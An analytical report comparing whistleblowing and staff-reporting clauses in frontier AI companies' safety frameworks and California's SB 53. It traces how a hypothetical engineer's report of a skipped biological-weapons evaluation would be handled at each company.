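According to Anthropic's summary, the framework covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also describes how the company tests and rates its models, limits the risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The summary does not mention staff reports, but this is only weak evidence that the framework omits them, because a short announcement could easily leave out a governance clause.

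The RSP clause, which includes a choice of recipients and a promise against retaliation, applies to noncompliance with the RSP. The anonymous channel, as Anthropic describes it, does too.

SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of their compliance frameworks too. If Anthropic is complying, either the RSP hotline accepts these reports in practice or the company has another process it has not described publicly. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding the compliance framework to the hotline's published description.

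The law also partly answers AIWI's question about Anthropic's policy, namely why raising an RSP concern internally should count as a legally protected activity. If a rule appears in both the RSP and the compliance framework, breaking it violates state law, and reporting the violation can be protected. The legal basis for protection is much harder to find when a rule appears only in the RSP.

According to thezvi, Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with "no binding provisions whatsoever" on the company's internal use of its own models. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from such use, but the description need not contain firm rules. If Calvin is right, an engineer who saw Anthropic use a dangerous model internally without the RSP's safeguards could report a breach of the RSP but would struggle to call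 it a violation of law. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin's list at length and, in thezvi's summary, defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

### Why a compliance framework might omit staff reports

The simplest explanation is that the law already covers staff reporting. SB 53 lists ten subjects a framework must describe and leaves staff reporting to the Labor Code, which applies regardless of what the framework says. A lawyer drafting from that list would have no reason to add an eleventh subject. However, the law guarantees the anonymous reporting process only to covered employees, so the framework could have extended it to contractors and everyone else.

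OpenAI and Anthropic may also have thought the promise belonged in their voluntary frameworks. Both companies kept those frameworks in force, each with a reporting clause. This explanation fits what they have said about how their documents relate, but it doesn't account for the rules that appear only in the compliance framework.

A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI left the clause out of its Frontier Governance Framework to avoid making it enforceable. If the clause were included, failing to "appropriately investigate" a staff report would violate that framework and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The same failure under the Preparedness Framework probably carries no penalty. xAI, the company that did put a reporting promise in its SB 53 framework, removed it six months later.

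That last explanation is inferred from the companies' incentives. xAI gave no reason for the removal, and neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's announcement of its own mentions such a concern. Amodei's defence of flexibility was about the compliance framework as a whole. The two innocent explanations are enough to account for what the companies published, though the legal risk would discourage them from adding a clause later.

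### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, briefly describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, without mentioning staff reporting. METR called New York's RAISE Act "otherwise quite similar" to California's law. It remains unclear whether the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to run a staff reporting process.

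Staff in New York may need such a provision less. The Institute for Law & AI considers the state's general whistleblower law broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when no one has broken a law. A New York contractor who reported a skipped safety test could therefore have legal protection that a San Francisco contractor in the same job would lack.

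## One breach reported under each framework

The table is based on the latest texts that can be confirmed as of December 2026. "Not stated" means that the document contains nothing on the point. Anthropic's row follows version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's row follows its April 2025 text, because it is unclear whether the rewrite that Constantin reported in August has produced a new version. Meta's row describes a protocol that the company was still developing when it published its framework.

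| Framework | What staff can report | Who can report | Who receives the report | Anonymity | Protection from retaliation | Investigation and feedback | Escalation and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Potential noncompliance with the RSP | Staff | A choice that includes the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO. A director if the report concerns the RSO's conduct. | Optional | Promised | Prompt investigation. Feedback not stated. | Board updated every quarter, and promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. Public notice optional. |
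| OpenAI, April 2025 | Potential violations and concerns about implementation | Any employee | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Appropriate" investigation. Feedback not stated. | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Concerns about the framework, its implementation or AI governance | Employees | Existing channels, not named | Optional | Promised | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, June 2026 | Critical incidents and imminent threats. Noncompliance not stated. | Employees | Not stated | Only as a possible feature of monitoring after release | Not stated | Investigation of incidents. Feedback not stated. | Incident reports to authorities where the law requires them |
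| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, second version | Noncompliance, and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Employees | The Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the internal governance function | Optional | Promised for good-faith reports of noncompliance and for refusing unlawful conduct | Regular updates to the reporter. Investigation not stated. | Not stated |
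| EU Code, July 2025 | Concerns about systemic risk. Noncompliance not stated. | Staff. For reports to authorities, anyone who learned the information through work for the company. | Internal channels, not named, or the authorities | Only for staff surveys | An example, for reports to authorities | An example: the company acts on reports "appropriately". Feedback not stated. | Not stated |

OpenAI's row has many gaps because its framework refers employees to a separate document, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, which covers most of the missing points. The other companies also have internal policies, but their frameworks do not link to them in this way.

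### The skipped evaluation

On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer in California learns that her company released a model the week before without running a biological-weapons evaluation. She works on those evaluations, so she is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. As far as she knows, the model has harmed nobody, and she can't tell whether the team skipped the evaluation on purpose. She reports it the same day. This example assumes that the texts in the table still apply.

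Before she can call this noncompliance, she has to find the rule that was broken. That is easiest with OpenAI's framework, which requires automated tests on every covered model before release. The company could still answer that the model was not covered. The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but to incremental updates only when their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount. Ruling out such an increase without running the tests seems hard. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides doubtful cases.

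Anthropic's version of the rule is looser. Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model's risks if the model is significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report documenting its evaluations of each publicly deployed model. Neither duty requires a particular test before a release. If the next Risk Report were due in May, Anthropic could run the missing evaluation in April and document it on time. The engineer would then be reporting a late test, and the RSO, who makes judgement calls on interpretation, might decide that nothing had gone wrong.

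Her position at Meta would be similar, since Meta has no fixed set of evaluations but must publish test results for each release. At xAI, managers could say that the yearly assessment was not yet due, but she could reply that they had no basis for finding the risks acceptable. The rest of the case assumes that each company's rule is clear and that the framework each company publishes under SB 53 also includes the evaluation.

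Once the rule is settled, the reporting texts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft cover her report, and Meta's protocol would too once it is in use. At xAI she could report the missing test only by presenting it as a possible incident. At Google she would have to rely on its Code of Conduct and persuade an ethics officer that the framework counts as a company policy. The Code of Practice would help her only indirectly. It refers to internal channels without limiting what staff can use them for, and it requires the company to list past non-adherence in its yearly assessment.

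She could report anonymously through Anthropic's hotline, OpenAI's Integrity Line or Microsoft's portal, and Meta's planned protocol also allows anonymous reports. At all four companies, however, the empty results folder might narrow the possible reporters to a handful of people, including her.

The recipients differ more. At Anthropic, the employee chooses who receives her report. OpenAI says that reports of possible legal or policy violations go to its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams. Microsoft doesn't name a recipient in its framework, and xAI and Google DeepMind don't provide for the report.

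### When she hears back and when the board learns

Few of the texts set deadlines. The table uses each company's own deadlines where it has any, then adds the two laws that might apply. Google, Meta and Microsoft all easily exceed SB 53's revenue threshold, so the law would cover them if their training runs were large enough.

| Source of the deadline | When the engineer hears back | When the board learns |
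|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No date | In the next quarterly update, by 30 June at the latest. Promptly after a finding that the report is correct and the safety risk is material. |
| OpenAI, if the report is classed as misconduct | Acknowledgement by 3 March and an update by about 31 March | No date |
| OpenAI, if the report is classed as an AI safety concern | When the review ends, with no date | No date |
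| Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | "Regular" updates, with no interval | Not stated |
| EU Code | Not stated | Not stated |
| SB 53, for large developers | By about 1 April, then every month | By 30 June at the latest |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, if the engineer worked in an EU country and its law covered her report | Acknowledgement by 8 March and feedback by early June | No date |

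The 30 June date follows from the word "quarterly", since neither Anthropic nor the California Legislature fixed a day in the quarter. If a company briefed its directors at the end of March, they would hear about the missing test within the month, but if it had already briefed them in February, the next update could come as late as 30 June, four months after the report, with the model in public use all that time.

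Anthropic's promise of prompt notice might not shorten the wait. Suppose the company runs the evaluation in mid-March and the model passes. The report is correct, but the RSO could reasonably say that the safety risk was not material, and the case would go into the ordinary quarterly update. The board would be due prompt notice if the model failed the late test.

At OpenAI, how long the engineer waits could depend on how she words her report. If she wrote that the missing test might violate California law, she would have a stronger case for using the misconduct process and getting its 31 March update. If she described the same facts as a safety concern, she might wait indefinitely for OpenAI's own reply, although SB 53 would still entitle her to monthly updates if she used the anonymous process.

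### If the recipient approved the skip

Suppose the person who receives the report is the one who let the release go ahead without the test. In advice written with OpenAI in mind, AIWI tells insiders to consider, before they report, how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem. In the original case, a busy manager might learn from the report that the test had not been run. Here the manager already knows, so the engineer needs a recipient who does not share the manager's interest in closing the case.

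This situation would be ordinary at Anthropic, because the RSO both approves releases and receives reports. The engineer can instead send her report to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line. Because the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must also be a director, who could have it on 1 March rather than in June.

That protection depends on someone recognising that the report is about the RSO. The engineer may know only that the results folder is empty, while the RSO who receives her report knows who approved the release. The clause doesn't specify who decides whether a report concerns the RSO's conduct. Anthropic could solve the problem by treating every report about a release decision as one about the RSO. Until it does, the engineer would be wise to report to the other executive, even if she has no complaint about the RSO.

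None of the four OpenAI teams that handle reports is responsible for approving releases, so this conflict is less likely at the start, but it could appear later. The SAG should have received the results of the missing test, so either it noticed the gap and let the release proceed, or it never saw a report. If Compliance then referred the engineer's concern to the SAG, the group would be reviewing its own work. Under the misconduct process, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case. AIWI's preliminary evaluation of the policy, summarised in its *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, found it unclear how separate the reporting system is from the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives.

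The same evaluation found that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't use attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, to withhold the investigation from a court case. If she were later dismissed and sued OpenAI, she might win the right to a hearing and still be unable to see what the investigators found about the skipped test.

Meta's reporting process is the worst for her, since both executives who can approve a release would receive her report and she could not leave them out. The governance function would also see the report and might object, but it has no stated route to the board. At xAI, her report might go to the risk owner who skipped the test. Microsoft and Google have company-wide channels that probably do not lead to the person who approved the release, though neither company promises this in its framework.

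If the engineer distrusted every internal recipient, she could go to California's Attorney General. A colleague in the EU could use the AI Office's online tool.

### If the reporter is a contractor

If the person who finds the empty folder instead works for an outside testing firm, several of the texts do not cover her, even though the facts and the date are the same.

| Framework | Can the contractor use the stated route? | What else might protect her? |
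|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably. The company encourages contractors to report, though it wrote its policy for employees and directors. | The promise to protect "reporters" from retaliation |
| OpenAI | Yes, under the Raising Concerns Policy. The framework itself refers only to employees. | The policy's ban on retaliation |
| Microsoft | Not clearly. The framework refers to employees. | Nothing stated |
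| xAI | Only through general feedback from outsiders | Nothing stated |
| Google DeepMind | No route stated | Nothing stated |
| Meta | No. The planned protocol is for employees. | Nothing stated |
| EU Code | The internal channels are for staff | The example on retaliation covers "any person" who informs the authorities |

OpenAI staff released this model, so she could report the breach to OpenAI without first telling her own employer. This is useful because her employer may want its testing contract renewed and might therefore hesitate to pass on her report.

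Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement agreements does not mention contractors. Anthropic explicitly lets the outside reviewers who comment on its Risk Reports publish concerns about its conduct in connection with the review, as long as they protect confidential information. An outside reviewer who noticed that the Risk Report had no biological evaluation could therefore say so publicly, but the contractor who was supposed to help run that evaluation has no such assurance.

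She would also have no deadline for a reply at Anthropic, because SB 53 gives the monthly updates only to covered employees. Anthropic's directors would still hear about her report in the quarterly update, because the company promises updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, whoever made them. At OpenAI, she could still expect the misconduct deadlines if Compliance accepted that her report concerned misconduct.

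### Where the clause should be

Most of what went well for the engineer came from specific written provisions, which companies put in different documents. Anthropic and Meta include a clause in their frameworks, Microsoft relies on company-wide channels, and OpenAI combines a short clause with a company-wide policy.

A clause in the framework is specific, so when the engineer reports at Anthropic, nobody can tell her that a missing evaluation is outside the hotline's scope. At Google, she might spend the first week arguing about what counts as a company policy. The clause is also public, so an outsider who heard about the skipped test could ask whether the board had received its update.

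Supporters could add that a framework is harder for a company to change unnoticed than a separate policy. Anthropic must publish each change to the RSP by the day it takes effect. In 2026, it published a change to its separate reporting policy several weeks after the change took effect. If the engineer had reported on 1 March of that year, she would have been following rules that the public could not yet read.

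But companies' records of changes to the frameworks themselves are mixed. At the start of July 2026, a week before version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic's list of RSP versions offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, in which Anthropic rewrote the reporting clause. xAI deleted its promise without a change log, and OpenAI left its new clause out of its list of key changes. Publishing the text is still useful because readers can find a change afterwards, but someone has to compare the two versions.

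The argument for a company-wide channel is that staff could not report a problem to the wrong place. Staff at Anthropic have to choose between an emergency system, a suggestions forum and the anonymous RSP channel, the three routes in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. A missing biological test on a model already in public use could plausibly belong in any of them. If the engineer posted in the forum, colleagues might fix the problem quickly, but it is doubtful whether Anthropic would count the post as a report that the board must hear about.

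This advantage is limited at OpenAI. Staff who use its single policy do not have to sort their concerns, but Compliance then sorts them into misconduct and AI safety concerns, which have very different deadlines. Compliance may be better placed to make that choice, since it knows the categories and a worried engineer probably does not. But the engineer may never learn that a different label would have brought a faster answer.

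Company-wide policies also tend to cover more people and more kinds of problem. The contractor is the clearest example, because OpenAI's policy covers her and its framework clause does not. The older edition, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), went further by giving all personnel, including extended workers, a responsibility to speak up about violations of company policy. A framework clause usually just permits reports. If several people had seen the empty folder, a duty to speak up would have given the cautious ones a reason to come forward and made the engineer's own report look less like a personal grievance.

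Neither position is better in all three versions of the case. If the company accepts that breaches of the framework are within scope, the original report can succeed by either route. Anthropic's clause works best when the person receiving the report approved the skip, because it brings in a director. Meta also has a dedicated clause, but it sends the complaint to the people it is about. OpenAI's company-wide policy works best for the contractor.

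A sensible framework would include the few promises that a reporter might need to hold the company to: breaches are reportable, someone who did not approve the decision will receive the report, and the board will be told by a fixed date. The forms, phone numbers and definitions could stay in the general policy. Some companies would resist making even these promises in a framework that SB 53 makes enforceable, which is a reason to keep the promises short and achievable.

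### How outside assessments treat the clauses

METR and the Future of Life Institute both compare the developers, but they measure different things, and neither measures quite what the engineer needs.

METR's comparison of frontier safety policies identifies elements that the policies share and quotes the relevant passages, without giving scores. Staff reports appear under accountability. The December 2025 edition quoted passages about employees raising concerns from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. A year later the table differs in two rows, because xAI has removed its passage and Meta has published one. The comparison gives quoted passages much the same standing whatever they commit the company to, so Microsoft's single sentence appears alongside Anthropic's full procedure. Readers can judge the difference if they read the quotations closely.

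The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies, including on the transparency of their whistleblowing policies and their use of non-disparagement agreements. AIWI reported these scores out of 10 on whether companies' agreements leave staff free to raise safety concerns, from what it called the January 2026 edition:

| Company | Score on agreements | Reporting clause in the framework, December 2026 |
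|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 7 | Yes, with most details in a separate policy |
| Google | 7 | None |
| Meta | 0 | Yes, for a protocol still in development |
| xAI | 0 | None for noncompliance |

AIWI gave no score for Microsoft. The institute has since published its summer 2026 edition, so the figures may have changed.

The two columns have little to do with each other, as Google and Meta show. Google scored well although its framework has no reporting route, and Meta scored zero although its later framework promises regular updates to people who make reports. Timing explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from what the criterion measures. An agreement not to criticise the company matters when someone leaves or speaks publicly, but it doesn't affect who opens the engineer's report on 1 March.

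The criterion grew out of events at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, resigned and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he believed refusing would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks.

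Kokotajlo also pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Such terms affect how much weight to give Anthropic's full marks, which AIWI attributed to an explicit statement that neither non-disclosure nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. The RSP's promise covers only non-disparagement, although Anthropic may have made the broader statement elsewhere.

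The index's criterion on published policies is more relevant to this case. Publication helps the engineer prepare, but OpenAI could score highly for transparency with a published policy that sets no deadline for dealing with her report.

In its summer 2026 edition, the institute found that five developers' frameworks, including xAI's, had become fuller, but xAI's covered staff reporting less fully than before. Someone deciding where to report a skipped test would need to know whether a complaint about a release reaches someone who did not approve it. Neither METR's comparison nor the scores AIWI described include this criterion, on which Anthropic would score well ahead of Meta.
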